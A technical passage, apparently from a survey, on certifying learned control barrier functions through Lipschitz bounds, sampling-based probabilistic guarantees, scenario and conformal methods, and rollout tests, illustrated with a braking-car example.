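The simplest upper bound on L_h is the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices. It is valid because ReLU, tanh and the other usual activations never increase the distance between two inputs. Robey and colleagues call this bound quite loose. For example, a network with two neurons can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each of its two weight matrices has norm √2, so the product is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product is too large because it counts both neurons as adding to the change at once, when only one is active at a time.

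Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, gives tighter bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced one such method, LipSDP, in 2019, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes it. The average slope of an activation between any two inputs lies in a known range, 0 to 1 for ReLU and tanh. For each neuron, this gives a quadratic inequality relating the change in its input to the change in its output. A solver then looks for nonnegative weights with which these inequalities together imply that the squared change in the network's output is at most t times the squared change in its input. The smallest t for which such weights exist gives the bound √t. For the two-neuron network, the method finds the exact value, 1.

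The original version also allowed weights that couple different neurons, and other researchers later found counterexamples to it. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) therefore uses one weight per neuron, which avoids the problem and still improves on the product of norms. This matters when certifying a barrier because a bound that is occasionally too small invalidates the certificate.

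Semidefinite methods scale poorly as networks get deeper, according to *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025). *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact methods, based on mixed-integer programming or branch and bound, but their running time is exponential. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

#### Local bounds

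All these bounds apply to the whole input space, but the grid argument uses L only between a state and its nearest grid point, so a separate constant for each neighbourhood is enough. For the car, the slope of m is steepest at 4 m/s, where the margin is at least 4/3. At 1 m/s, where the margin can be as low as 1/3, the slope is only 1.05. If the program uses the largest slope within r of each grid point, r can rise to 0.147, and about 740 points suffice instead of 3,600.

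Bound propagation can compute local Lipschitz constants for a network by carrying a range of possible values through it layer by layer. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* notes that these bounds become uninformative on a large domain, but that in a small enough neighbourhood an algorithm can approximate the local constant to any accuracy in polynomial time. The neighbourhoods in a grid check are small, so local bounds suit it well. Formal verifiers bound the margin directly over each cell, without using L.

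Continuous-time barriers also need L_∇, and fewer methods exist for bounding it. Robey and colleagues wrote in 2020 that few results gave accurate upper bounds for the gradient of a network, and that sampling was the only general method they knew of.

#### Estimates from sampled pairs

Sampling is the easiest way to estimate L. The program draws many pairs of states, divides the difference in m by the distance between the two states in each pair, and keeps the largest ratio. By definition no ratio can exceed L, so the result is a lower bound on L, while the theorem requires an upper bound. A certificate based on this estimate is therefore not a proof, however many grid points the program tests.

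The error can be large in the cases that the check is meant to catch. The earlier car candidate has a ripple whose value and slope are both zero at every whole metre. Pairs of states at whole-metre distances give the Lipschitz constant of the smooth barrier, and a grid of such points then appears to certify a function that lets the car crash. Random pairs would expose that ripple, but both random pairs and the grid can miss a narrower one.

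Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimate the Lipschitz constant L_F of their closed loop by the largest ratio over sampled pairs, since their controller is the solution of an optimisation problem and F has no simple formula. They mention combining a bound for the controller with one for the dynamics as an alternative, but leave the study of such methods to others. They describe the sampled estimate as a lower bound, so the 273,676 tests establish the barrier condition only if L_F is no more than 1.4325.

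*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) describes a correction based on extreme value theory that can raise the estimate above every observed ratio. The method collects many maximal ratios, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to them, and uses the distribution's location parameter, which is its upper endpoint, as L. This is more careful than using the largest observed ratio, but the result is still an estimate, extrapolated from pairs that may all have missed the steepest part of the function.

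The planar example in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* has a similar weakness. Robey and colleagues checked every condition of their theorem numerically, using the gradient norm at each sample as the local Lipschitz constant. The theorem requires a bound on the slope throughout the neighbourhood of each sample, and the slope at the sample itself can be smaller than the slope nearby. The difference may well be slight, since the function is smooth and the covering radii are only about 0.017 for the safe samples and 0.033 for the unsafe ones. But a strict proof would have to bound the difference, and their calculation does not.

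### Building the bound into training

A designer who trains a network first and computes L afterwards may find that the required grid has too many points to check. Changing the network to reduce L also changes the margins, so the designer has to repeat the check. The 2021 paper on stochastic systems has this circular dependence even with quadratic barriers, because the Lipschitz bound depends on the barrier's coefficients and the conditions used to find the coefficients depend on the bound. To address this, several groups have made the Lipschitz condition part of the training problem.

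In 2020, Robey and colleagues posed a training problem that requires h to be at least γ_safe at the safe samples and at most −γ_unsafe in a ring around the data. It also requires h' + κh to be at least γ_dyn under the expert's input. Each threshold divided by the matching Lipschitz constant gives the largest permitted covering radius for that set of samples. The problem also caps the Lipschitz constants, so that any solution satisfies the theorem. Using the expert's input avoids maximizing over inputs, but the same input then has to work throughout the sample's neighbourhood.

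These requirements can conflict. Where the safe samples meet the ring, h has to rise from −γ_unsafe to γ_safe between neighbouring samples, and it cannot rise that steeply if its Lipschitz constant is small. The paper therefore drops the first requirement for safe samples less than (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h from the ring, which leaves a buffer where h can change sign.

Limits on Lipschitz constants are hard to enforce during training, so Robey and colleagues solved the training problem without these limits, then computed the constants and adjusted the thresholds until the conditions held. They completed this procedure for the planar system, whose barrier was a weighted sum of 200 cosine functions. For a six-variable problem with two aircraft, they trained a neural network with two layers of 64 units and tested it in simulated flights, which is a different and weaker kind of evidence. Lindemann,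 Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extended the conditions to uncertain dynamics and to states estimated from camera images, still using sample density and Lipschitz constants.

In a 2023 paper on systems with unknown dynamics, Anand and Zamani brought the bound into neural barrier training. Their method limits the network's Lipschitz constant during training so that a finite set of samples is enough to verify the whole state space. Tayal, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment* (2024) that the method covers only deterministic systems in discrete time. In continuous time, the barrier condition contains the gradient of h, so bounding the network's Lipschitz constant alone is not enough.

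Tayal and colleagues supply the missing bounds for continuous-time systems with random noise. Noise adds second derivatives of h to the barrier condition, so they have to limit three constants, for the network, its gradient and its second-derivative term. Before training, they fix these limits and the covering radius r, which together determine the amount Lr that every sample must have to spare. The loss then has three parts:

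- penalties at the samples, as in ordinary training but with the extra margin;
- a penalty that grows without limit as the network approaches one of its Lipschitz limits, which they express as semidefinite conditions of the LipSDP type;
- a penalty if the margin achieved at the samples is smaller than Lr.

Training continues until all three parts meet their targets. In principle, the network is then a valid barrier and needs no separate verification. Tayal and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a mobile robot avoiding an obstacle, and reported larger safe regions than a baseline method. Their conditions for the two derivative terms apply to networks with a single hidden layer. Training may never reach the targets, because a network with tight Lipschitz limits may be unable to separate safe states from unsafe ones with enough margin.

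The guarantee also depends on a correct formula for L, and the published one is incomplete. It adds the Lipschitz bounds for h and the second-derivative term to a multiple of the bound for h's gradient, but it omits the product L_h·L_F, which accounts for how the dynamics vary from state to state. For a linear candidate, the gradient is constant, so the last two bounds can be zero, leaving only L_h. Without noise and with κ = 1, the formula then gives L = L_h = 2.06 for the car's 1.8-second rule, h = d − 1.8v, but the margin's Lipschitz constant is 2.97. Adding the missing term makes the formula a valid upper bound, but it also increases L, so the training samples have to be closer together.

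## Bounding the fraction of bad states from random samples

A grid check needs many points because every state must have a grid point close to it. Bounding the fraction of bad states takes far less computation. This can be done with random samples and without a Lipschitz constant, and the number of samples required does not depend on the number of state variables.

### No failures in N samples

Fix a candidate and draw N states independently from some distribution over the claimed safe set, for example the uniform one. Test whether m(x) ≥ 0 at each. Let p be the unknown probability that a state drawn this way is bad. Each sample passes with probability 1 − p, so all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is greater than ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^N. Now choose N large enough that

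(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

A candidate whose fraction p of bad states exceeds ε then passes every test with probability at most β. If no test fails, the designer can state that p ≤ ε, and this procedure produces a false statement with probability at most β.

Solving for N gives N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)), which is close to ln(1/β)/ε when ε is small. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻⁶, the test needs 138,149 samples. This number does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network. At a million margins per second, the test takes about a seventh of a second, compared with sixteen months for the six-dimensional grid.

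The same argument applies to the other two conditions, with samples from the unsafe states and from the required starting states. If each of the three tests has failure probability at most β, then by the union bound the joint statement has failure probability at most 3β.

### When some samples fail

A single failure proves that the candidate is not a CBF. The share of bad states may still be small, and the binomial distribution bounds it. If k of the N samples fail, take ε to be the value at which

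Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer when the true fraction is ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N.

The bound ε is valid even though it is computed from k, the number of failures in the same sample. Let ε(k) be the bound after k failures. It rises with k, so it is below the true fraction p only when k is at most some number k*. Since ε(k*) < p, the probability of k* or fewer failures at the true fraction is less than β, so the bound is too low with probability less than β. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, recommend intervals of this kind for certifying safety from pass-or-fail tests.

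For N = 138,149 and β = 10⁻⁶ the bounds are:

| Failures | Observed fraction | Bound ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

The designer needs about 344,000 samples to reach ε = 10⁻⁴ with ten failures. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) gives a simpler sufficient number, N ≥ (2/ε)(k + ln(1/β)), which is 476,000 here. In both cases, the designer has to fix N before sampling. Adding samples until the bound is small enough amounts to running several tests, so β has to be divided among them.

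### What ε and β measure

The violation fraction ε limits the candidate's bad states to at most one in 10,000, weighted by the sampling distribution. A random sample could still miss a larger bad set, and the failure probability β is the bound on that chance, here one in a million. The sample size N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so lowering β to 10⁻¹² doubles the sample. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, set β to 10⁻¹⁶ and treat the remaining doubt as practically unimportant.

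Reducing ε tenfold takes ten times as many samples, and no finite sample brings ε to zero. Samari and colleagues therefore warn that a guarantee of this type cannot exclude rare violations that may be critical. The test also does not account for severity, so a state with a margin of −0.000001 counts the same as one with a margin of −100.

β is easily mistaken for the probability that a certified candidate has too many bad states. Suppose a training method only ever produces candidates with two bad states in 10,000. Each has a chance of about 10⁻¹² of passing all 138,149 tests, but any that does pass receives a false certificate. β limits how often such candidates pass, whatever share of all candidates they make up.

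### Three sampling distributions

The bound holds only for the distribution the samples come from. Three choices of distribution are natural, and each gives a different statement.

It is easiest to draw states uniformly from the operating region. Bad states lie in the claimed safe set by definition, so any draw outside it passes automatically. This has little effect for the car, whose claimed safe set fills 87 per cent of the rectangle, but it is a serious problem for the quadcopter of Liu and colleagues, whose smallest learned set filled 0.006 per cent of the domain. Only about 8 of 138,149 uniform draws would land in that set. The conclusion that at most 0.01 per cent of the domain is bad would be true even if every state in the set were bad.

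Uniform samples from the claimed safe set bound the fraction of bad states in that set. Lin and Bansal obtain these samples by rejection sampling. For the smallest quadcopter set, this would require drawing about 2.3 billion states to keep 138,149. Although N does not depend on the dimension, the computation needed to collect N samples may depend on it.

A small share of the volume can contain a large share of the states that the machine visits in use, and the designer may care most about those states. In the car's claimed safe set, the strip where h lies between 0 and 0.87 millimetres makes up one ten-thousandth of the area. A candidate could be bad throughout a strip like this and still satisfy the bound. Yet the safety filter leads cars towards the boundary. If a driver keeps pressing forwards, the filter holds the car at h' = −κh, so with κ = 1 the spare distance halves every 0.7 seconds.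 A car that starts with one metre to spare then enters the strip after about seven seconds and stays there.

Sampling states recorded in use would bound the fraction of bad states encountered in that use. But the binomial formula requires independent samples, and successive states in a run are similar, so each run can safely contribute only one randomly chosen state. Samari and colleagues note that needing a separate run for every sample mainly suits simulators. The distribution of states also changes with the driver, the task and the controller, so installing the filter changes it too.

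### The scenario approach and conformal prediction

Papers on learned barriers often derive the binomial bound from one of two more general theories.

The scenario approach handles optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints, one for each possible state. It imposes the constraints only at N random states, called scenarios, and solves the resulting smaller problem. If the problem is convex and has d decision variables, there are at most d scenarios whose removal would change the solution. A theorem by Campi and Garatti, presented by Samari and colleagues, bounds the probability that the solution violates the constraint on more than a fraction ε of states. The bound is the binomial sum above with k replaced by d − 1.

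Testing a fixed candidate is a problem with one variable, the largest s such that m(x_i) ≥ s at every sample. This s is the lowest sampled margin. With d = 1, the sum is just (1 − ε)^N, which gives the zero-failure bound if s is nonnegative. The designer may also discard the k lowest margins before solving. This generally multiplies the sum by an extra factor, but with one variable the factor is 1 and the result is the k-failure formula.

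Split conformal prediction began as a way to attach error rates to a trained model's predictions. It scores each item in a calibration set that was not used for training, and here the score can be the margin. If there are no ties, a new state's margin is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places when ranked with the N calibration margins. It therefore falls below the (k + 1)th lowest calibration margin with probability (k + 1)/(N + 1).

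For k = 0 and N = 138,149, the conformal figure is about seven in a million, much smaller than ε = 10⁻⁴. They differ because the conformal figure is an average over all the calibration samples that one might have drawn. A bound that fails in only a fraction β of draws also depends on how the probability varies around that average. The probability follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k, whose tail is again the binomial sum.

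The two theories agree because they compute the probability of the same event. Let t be the margin that exactly a fraction ε of states fall below. The event is that the (k + 1)th lowest sampled margin is above t, which happens only if at most k samples fall below t. The number of samples below t is binomial. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove the link by writing the conformal ranking as a one-variable scenario problem, and *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) treats the two error probabilities as one quantity.

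In both theories, however, the designer has to choose k before seeing the data. Lin and Bansal instead count the failures first and then set the conformal error rate to match. Coppola and Mazo, O'Sullivan and colleagues, and Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, all object to this. Replacing β by β/(N + 1) lets conformal prediction use an observed k, because the bound then holds for every possible k at once. In an experiment by Dietrich and colleagues with 15,000 test samples, this correction raised the average bound from 0.0073 to 0.0084. The Clopper-Pearson argument needs no correction. Lin and Bansal's derivation is incorrect, but their bound for a fixed set is correct because their formula is the same as the classical one.

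The classical test fixes the threshold at m = 0 and lets ε vary with the data, whereas conformal prediction fixes the error rate and lets the threshold vary. Conformal prediction can therefore support a statement such as "all but 0.01 per cent of states have a margin of at least −0.02", which helps a designer judge how badly a candidate fails. *CP-NCBF* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) computes such a threshold for neural CBFs from samples of the whole state space.

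### Reusing the training samples

These calculations all assume that the candidate was chosen independently of the test samples. If training used those samples, (1 − p)^N is no longer the probability that all N pass, because the optimiser has adjusted the network to pass at those states. The rippled car barrier is an extreme example.

One way to recover a bound is to make the problem convex. If the barrier is a weighted sum of fixed functions and the controller is also fixed, h' + κh is linear in the weights, and the scenario theorem applies with d equal to the number of variables. For 200 weights, as in the sum of cosines that Robey and colleagues fitted, ε = 10⁻⁴ and β = 10⁻⁶ would require about 2.7 million independent samples. If the program instead tests the best input at each state, the problem is generally not convex even for this barrier, because different weights can satisfy the condition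 with different inputs. The convexity argument also doesn't cover a neural network barrier, which is not linear in its weights.

A compression argument does without convexity. Suppose that training on some c of the N samples would have produced exactly the same candidate. The other N − c samples then act as fresh tests of it. Since the data determined which c samples mattered, the bound has to allow for every possible choice:

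C(N, c) (1 − ε)^(N−c) ≤ β.

With N = 138,149 and c = 100 fixed in advance, this gives an ε of about 0.006, sixty times the value for fresh samples. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) builds on a sharper theorem. Its procedure trains on a small subset, adds the data point that the current design handles worst, and repeats until the design passes on all the remaining data. The size of the final subset, called the compression set, determines the bound, and any training algorithm can be used inside the loop. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) and *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) also track a compression set while training a neural certificate.

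These methods are useful when data come from expensive experiments, because setting some aside for testing leaves less for training. With a simulator or a known model, new states are easy to generate, and a fresh test sample gives a better bound with a simpler argument.

### From a small fraction to every state

A Lipschitz constant can turn the bound on the fraction into a claim about every state. Suppose N samples drawn uniformly from a region of volume V all pass the stricter test from the grid method, m(x) ≥ Lr. Then, with confidence 1 − β, the states that would fail this test occupy a volume of at most εV.

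A ball of radius r in n dimensions has volume ω_n r^n, where ω_n is the volume of the unit ball. If εV is smaller than that, no ball of radius r fits inside the set of states with margin below Lr. Every state in that set then appears to lie within distance r of a state with margin at least Lr, which need not be one of the samples. The Lipschitz bound gives m ≥ 0 at both states. The conclusion no longer contains ε, but β remains because the sample was random.

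Mulagaleti and Del Prete use this argument in each layer of their discrete-time scheme, with the larger radii that the inner layers permit. If each of q layers has confidence 1 − β, they obtain a joint confidence of (1 − β)^q. They bound the fraction with a general inequality for averages, which gives

ε = 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

For 138,149 samples and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The zero-failure bound gives 10⁻⁴ from the same samples, so using it would more than halve the number of samples required. Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest looking for a tighter bound.

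No such improvement removes the dependence on dimension. Combining the ball condition with N ≈ ln(1/β)/ε gives

N ≈ ln(1/β) V / (ω_n r^n),

in which r appears to the power n. Take the radius from the car example, 0.066, and a cube of side 10. In the plane this formula requires about 100,000 samples, compared with 11,664 grid points. In six dimensions it requires about 3 × 10¹³, compared with 4 × 10¹³ grid points. Conversely, 138,149 clean samples from the six-dimensional cube show only that no ball with a radius of more than 1.6 falls short throughout.

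### Edges and thin corners

If no large ball consists entirely of states that fall short, then every state that falls short is near a good one, except possibly at the edge of the region. For example, if the region has one state variable between 0 and 10 and the states below 1 fall short, the largest ball inside that set is an interval of radius ½. But the state 0 is a distance of 1 from the nearest good state. A ball around 0 with radius slightly over ½ leaves the set that falls short only because it extends below 0, outside the region, where no states were tested.

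Mulagaleti and Del Prete overlook this case in their proof, where they derive the nearby good state directly from the definition of the largest ball. In one dimension the error is a factor of two, and sharp corners make it larger. In a two-dimensional wedge with an angle of 10 degrees, the distance from the tip to the nearest good state can be more than twelve times the radius of the largest disc of bad states.

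In a thin layer, limiting the radius of balls of bad states does not limit how far a bad state can be from a good one, and the scheme deliberately uses thin layers. If a long stretch of a thin shell is bad, the largest ball inside it has a radius of only half the shell's thickness, but the middle of the stretch may be far from any good state in that layer. With the values from Mulagaleti and Del Prete's example and γ̄ = 0.4, the recursion that selects the 32 layers makes the outermost one only about two millionths wide in h. The permitted radius there is 0.0034. Unless h is almost flat, no ball of that radius fits in the layer, so the condition on balls holds even if every state in the layer is bad. The conclusion might still hold because of good states in layers further inside, but the proof does not use them. The point counts that Mulagaleti and Del Prete report are unaffected, because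 they come from covering each layer with samples.

One can repair the argument by measuring how much of each ball lies inside the region. If a state has no good state within r, every state in the part of its ball inside the region is bad. The bound on the fraction of bad states rules this out only if that part's volume exceeds εV. Where the boundary is smooth and r is small, about half of a ball centred on the boundary lies inside, so the required number of samples roughly doubles. At a corner of an n-dimensional box, only 1/2^n of the ball lies inside. For the six-dimensional cube, this multiplies the number of samples by 64, to about 2 × 10¹⁵, which is fifty times as many as the grid needs. Samari and colleagues' theorem for random samples with a Lipschitz bound includes a term that depends on the region's geometry, which could account for this correction.

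Alternatively, the designer can sample from a larger region that extends a distance r beyond the states to be certified. Every relevant ball then lies inside the sampled region, so the original argument holds with the new, larger V. However, the candidate must also pass the stricter test in the added band, including where h is negative, and a valid barrier may fail there.

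## From bad states to unsafe trajectories

The bound on the fraction of bad states applies to states drawn one at a time. A machine in use passes through a long sequence of states, and a single bad state can let it leave the claimed safe set. A small fraction of bad states therefore doesn't limit the fraction of starting states that lead to an accident.

### A layer that every crash crosses

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to make the gap large. A designer believes that the car can brake at 2.5 m/s², when it can only brake at 2 m/s², and so uses the candidate h = d − v²/5 with κ = 100. The claimed safe set is the part of the rectangle 0 ≤ d ≤ 10 m, 0 ≤ v ≤ 4 m/s where d ≥ v²/5.

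The best available input is full braking, which gives h' = −v + 4v/5 = −v/5. The barrier margin is therefore

m = 100h − v/5,

and a state is bad when h lies between 0 and v/500. These states form a layer along the boundary of the set, 8 millimetres thick at 4 m/s and thinner at lower speeds. The layer has an area of 0.016, and the whole set has an area of 35.7, so about 0.045 per cent of the states are bad.

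The car cannot avoid the wall from any state with d < v²/4, whatever input it uses. In the claimed safe set, these states lie between d = v²/5 and d = v²/4. Their area is 1.07, which is about 3 per cent of the set and 67 times the area of the bad layer. A test of 1,000 random states has a 64 per cent chance of finding no bad state. If the designer instead simulated full braking from each of those states, the chance of seeing no crash would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

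A car 3.6 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s needs 4 metres to stop. The state still passes the test easily, because h is 0.4 and the margin is 39.2. Under full braking, the car spends almost 0.6 seconds in good states. It then crosses the bad layer in a hundredth of a second, leaves the claimed safe set 1.6 metres from the wall, and hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

Every crash passes through the bad layer. A car that reaches the wall while still moving has h < 0, so it must have crossed the boundary h = 0 on the way, and the bad layer covers all of that boundary except the point where the car is stopped at the wall. The layer can be very thin because a braking car crosses it in only about 1/κ seconds.

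The thickness of the layer depends on κ but the braking distance does not, so 3 per cent of the set is doomed whether κ is 1 or 10,000. With κ = 1, about 4.5 per cent of the set is bad, and the bad states include every doomed state below 4 m/s, so a random test would expose the problem quickly. With κ = 10,000, the candidate would pass even the earlier test of 138,149 states 54 per cent of the time.

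Three per cent is also the best case, because it assumes full braking from the start. Suppose instead that the driver tries to hold a steady speed and relies on the safety filter to brake. With κ = 100, the filter first slows the car when h falls to v/100, which is 4 centimetres at 4 m/s. At any speed above 0.2 m/s, the car is then too close to the wall to stop. As a result, at least 94 per cent of the starting states in the claimed safe set end in a crash.

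### Guarantees for a single step

Several methods certify only what happens over one time step, though the names of their guarantees can suggest more. Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, call a set ε almost-invariant if the states that leave it in one step make up at most a fraction ε of the region. With full braking and steps of a hundredth of a second, the states that leave the car's claimed safe set in one step are almost exactly the bad layer. The set is therefore almost-invariant with ε of about 0.04 per cent, even though 3 per cent of it is doomed.

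Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, deliberately limit their guarantee to one step. They study systems known only through a simulator or recorded data, and they consider predictions for such systems reliable for just one or a few steps. They find a barrier by linear programming and guarantee that most states in the resulting set have some input that keeps the system in the set at the next step. They add that this guarantee "can be applied recursively" for as long as the system stays in the set. But the guarantee is for a state drawn from a fixed reference distribution, here the uniform one. After the first step, the state generally has a different distribution, so the guarantee doesn't bound the probability that this new state is one of the exceptions.

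Extending the bound from one step to a whole trajectory requires knowing how densely the states bunch together along the way. This is easy for full braking, which shifts and shears areas of the (d, v) plane without shrinking them, so moving cars are never packed more densely than at the start. At most 0.045 per cent of the cars are therefore in the bad layer at each step. A car takes at most two seconds to stop, or 200 steps of a hundredth of a second, and every doomed car is in the layer at one of those steps. So at most 200 × 0.045 = 9 per cent of the cars are doomed, compared with the true figure of 3 per cent.

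The same calculation is useless for the driver who holds a steady speed. A car moving just above 0.2 m/s can take 50 seconds to reach the wall, and 0.045 per cent per step over those 5,000 steps adds up to more than 100 per cent. The filter also concentrates cars near the boundary, which raises the probability at each step.

A guarantee about the state several steps ahead may not cover the steps in between. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with a repeating motion, such as a walking robot, and looks at the state once per cycle. The method shrinks a candidate set until few sampled states leave it, then tests the final set on fresh samples. For an artificial system with two state variables, 2,000 fresh samples gave an average bound of 1.1 per cent on the share of states that leave the set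 at the next cycle, with β = 10⁻⁹. The version for n cycles bounds the probability that the state is outside the set after exactly n cycles, so a trajectory that leaves at the third cycle and returns by the tenth would count as a success at n = 10.

### When a small bad set does little harm

Bad states are less dangerous if the surrounding good states push the system back. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, prove a result of this kind for a Lyapunov function V, which normally falls along every trajectory until the system comes to rest. The result allows V to rise in a small part of the region if it falls everywhere else at a rate of at least aV for some fixed a > 0.

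Their argument is geometric. The rate of change of V has a Lipschitz constant, so if V is rising at some state, a ball of a certain radius around that state must lie in the bad set, where V does not fall fast enough. A trajectory along which V keeps rising is therefore surrounded by a tube that lies in the bad set. If each connected piece of the bad set has a volume of at most ε, the tube has to be short. The system always moves at some minimum speed in the region, so it soon leaves the piece, and by then V has risen by at most a constant times ε. V then falls again in the good states around the piece.

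The conclusion holds for trajectories that start slightly inside the region. The main term of the required buffer is proportional to ε^(1/n), where ε bounds the volume of the bad set and n is the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, an ε of one millionth makes this factor one tenth. The paper mentions random sampling as a way to bound this volume, so testing random states could provide ε.

A barrier has no such protection, because the barrier condition allows h to fall at good states as long as it does not fall too fast. A trajectory can therefore reach the edge of the claimed safe set with no margin left, and a thin layer of bad states there is enough to let it leave the set. For the over-optimistic car candidate, no input makes h rise while the car is moving. For the cautious candidate h = d − v²/3, full braking makes h rise at a rate of v/3. If training had left small bad patches in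 a candidate like that, a controller that braked fully near the boundary could make up for the drop in h across them.

### Sampling whole rollouts

A more direct test is to draw starting states from the claimed safe set and simulate the machine from each one. Each rollout uses the same controller and runs for a fixed time T, and it fails if it reaches an unsafe state. The binomial bound applies to failed rollouts as it did to bad states, so ε now limits the fraction of starting states from which the machine reaches an unsafe state within T seconds. Unlike the test of the barrier condition, rollouts do not need the gradient of h.

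Lin and Bansal published an influential form of this test in 2024, for sets from learned value functions. The value of a state is the smallest clearance the system will have over the next T seconds if it acts as well as possible, so a positive value means it can avoid a collision. They trained a neural network to satisfy the differential equation that defines the value. The network also supplies a controller, which chooses the input that raises the learned value fastest. If the network were exact, every state with a positive learned value would be safe. Because it is not, they accepted only states whose learned value was above a threshold, and used rollouts to find how high the threshold had to be.

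The main example has three vehicles moving in a plane at a constant speed of 0.6. Each vehicle can only steer, and its state is two position coordinates and a heading, for nine state variables in total. A collision occurs when two vehicles come within 0.25 of each other. In one sample of 3,684,118 rollouts, 731 ended in a collision. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, the binomial bound gives an ε of about 0.027 per cent.

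An earlier method by the same authors accepted a set only if no rollout failed, so a few outliers could force the threshold up and exclude many safe states. The 2024 method lets the designer accept some failures and state a weaker guarantee. When the safety level dropped from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent, the assured volume rose from 0.56 to 0.81. If a designer tries a thousand thresholds on the same rollouts, and each guarantee has a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being wrong, the probability that any of them is wrong is at most 10⁻¹³.

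A lower threshold helps only if the learned values rank the states roughly correctly by safety. When they do not, Lin and Bansal correct the values. They keep the controller fixed, simulate it from many states, and retrain the network to predict the smallest clearance in each rollout. Errors on the cautious side get a thousandth of the weight of dangerous ones, because only dangerous errors raise the threshold. They tried this on the three vehicles and on a rocket with six state variables that must reach a landing zone. The table gives the volume they could assure at a safety level of 99.99 per cent.

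| Problem | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | 0.782 | 0.80 |
| Rocket landing | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last problem, the rocket also has to avoid forbidden parts of the airspace. No threshold on the original network gave a set that met the required level, although the controller derived from it could land the rocket safely from a sizeable set of states. In the simpler landing problem, much of the gain came from states whose trajectories leave the region used in training. The learned values there were too pessimistic, but the controller still worked.

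### Certificates learned from trajectories

Counting failed rollouts estimates how often one controller fails, but it does not produce a function that explains why the other trajectories are safe or that a designer could use to build a new controller. Another approach is to learn a barrier from whole trajectories and bound the probability that the barrier fails on a new trajectory.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos do this in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, for systems without a control input. Their barrier has to be nonnegative at the starting states and negative at the unsafe ones. In place of the usual barrier condition, they require

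h' > −(h_start − h_unsafe)/T

along each trajectory, where h_start is the lowest value of h at any starting state and h_unsafe is the highest value at any unsafe state. During T seconds, h then cannot fall far enough to reach an unsafe value.

A computer stores each trajectory only at certain times, so the condition could fail in between. To rule this out, the method tests the average slope of h between successive times and requires a margin equal to the longest time step multiplied by the system's maximum speed and the Lipschitz constant of h'. The grid argument works the same way, but here the gaps are in time instead of throughout the state space, so the number of points does not grow exponentially with the dimension.

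The bound on failures comes from the size of the compression set. For a model of a jet engine with two state variables, 1,000 trajectories gave an ε of 1.5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, in about six minutes. An older method that uses pairs of successive states needed 257,149 pairs and 85 minutes, but its conclusion covers every trajectory with the same confidence. For a system with four state variables, the older method would have needed at least 10¹⁹ samples, while the trajectory method used 100 trajectories and gave an ε of 21 per cent.

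An ε of 21 per cent is a weak guarantee, and plain counting can give a tighter one if the only question is whether trajectories are safe. If none of those 100 trajectories reached an unsafe state, the zero-failure formula gives 11 per cent at the same confidence. For the 1,000 jet engine trajectories it gives 0.5 per cent. The certificate's bound is looser because the certificate is learned from the same data that supports the bound. The authors present the certificate as a step towards designing a controller and a barrier together, which they had not yet done. Their companion paper, *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis*, covers discrete-time systems and includes tasks where the system has to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

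Versions of the method also exist for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a controller by trial and error. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, take a fixed learned controller and a simulator that assigns a penalty for unsafe behaviour at each step. From sampled trajectories, they fit a linear barrier and bound the probability that the total penalty inside the barrier's region exceeds a limit.

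*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) extends this work by labeling whole trajectories, rather than single states, as safe or unsafe. This is necessary for rules such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed over some period, because no single state shows whether the vehicle has broken the rule. The guarantee assumes that the trajectories seen in training are representative of those in deployment under the same controller.

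### From most trajectories to all of them

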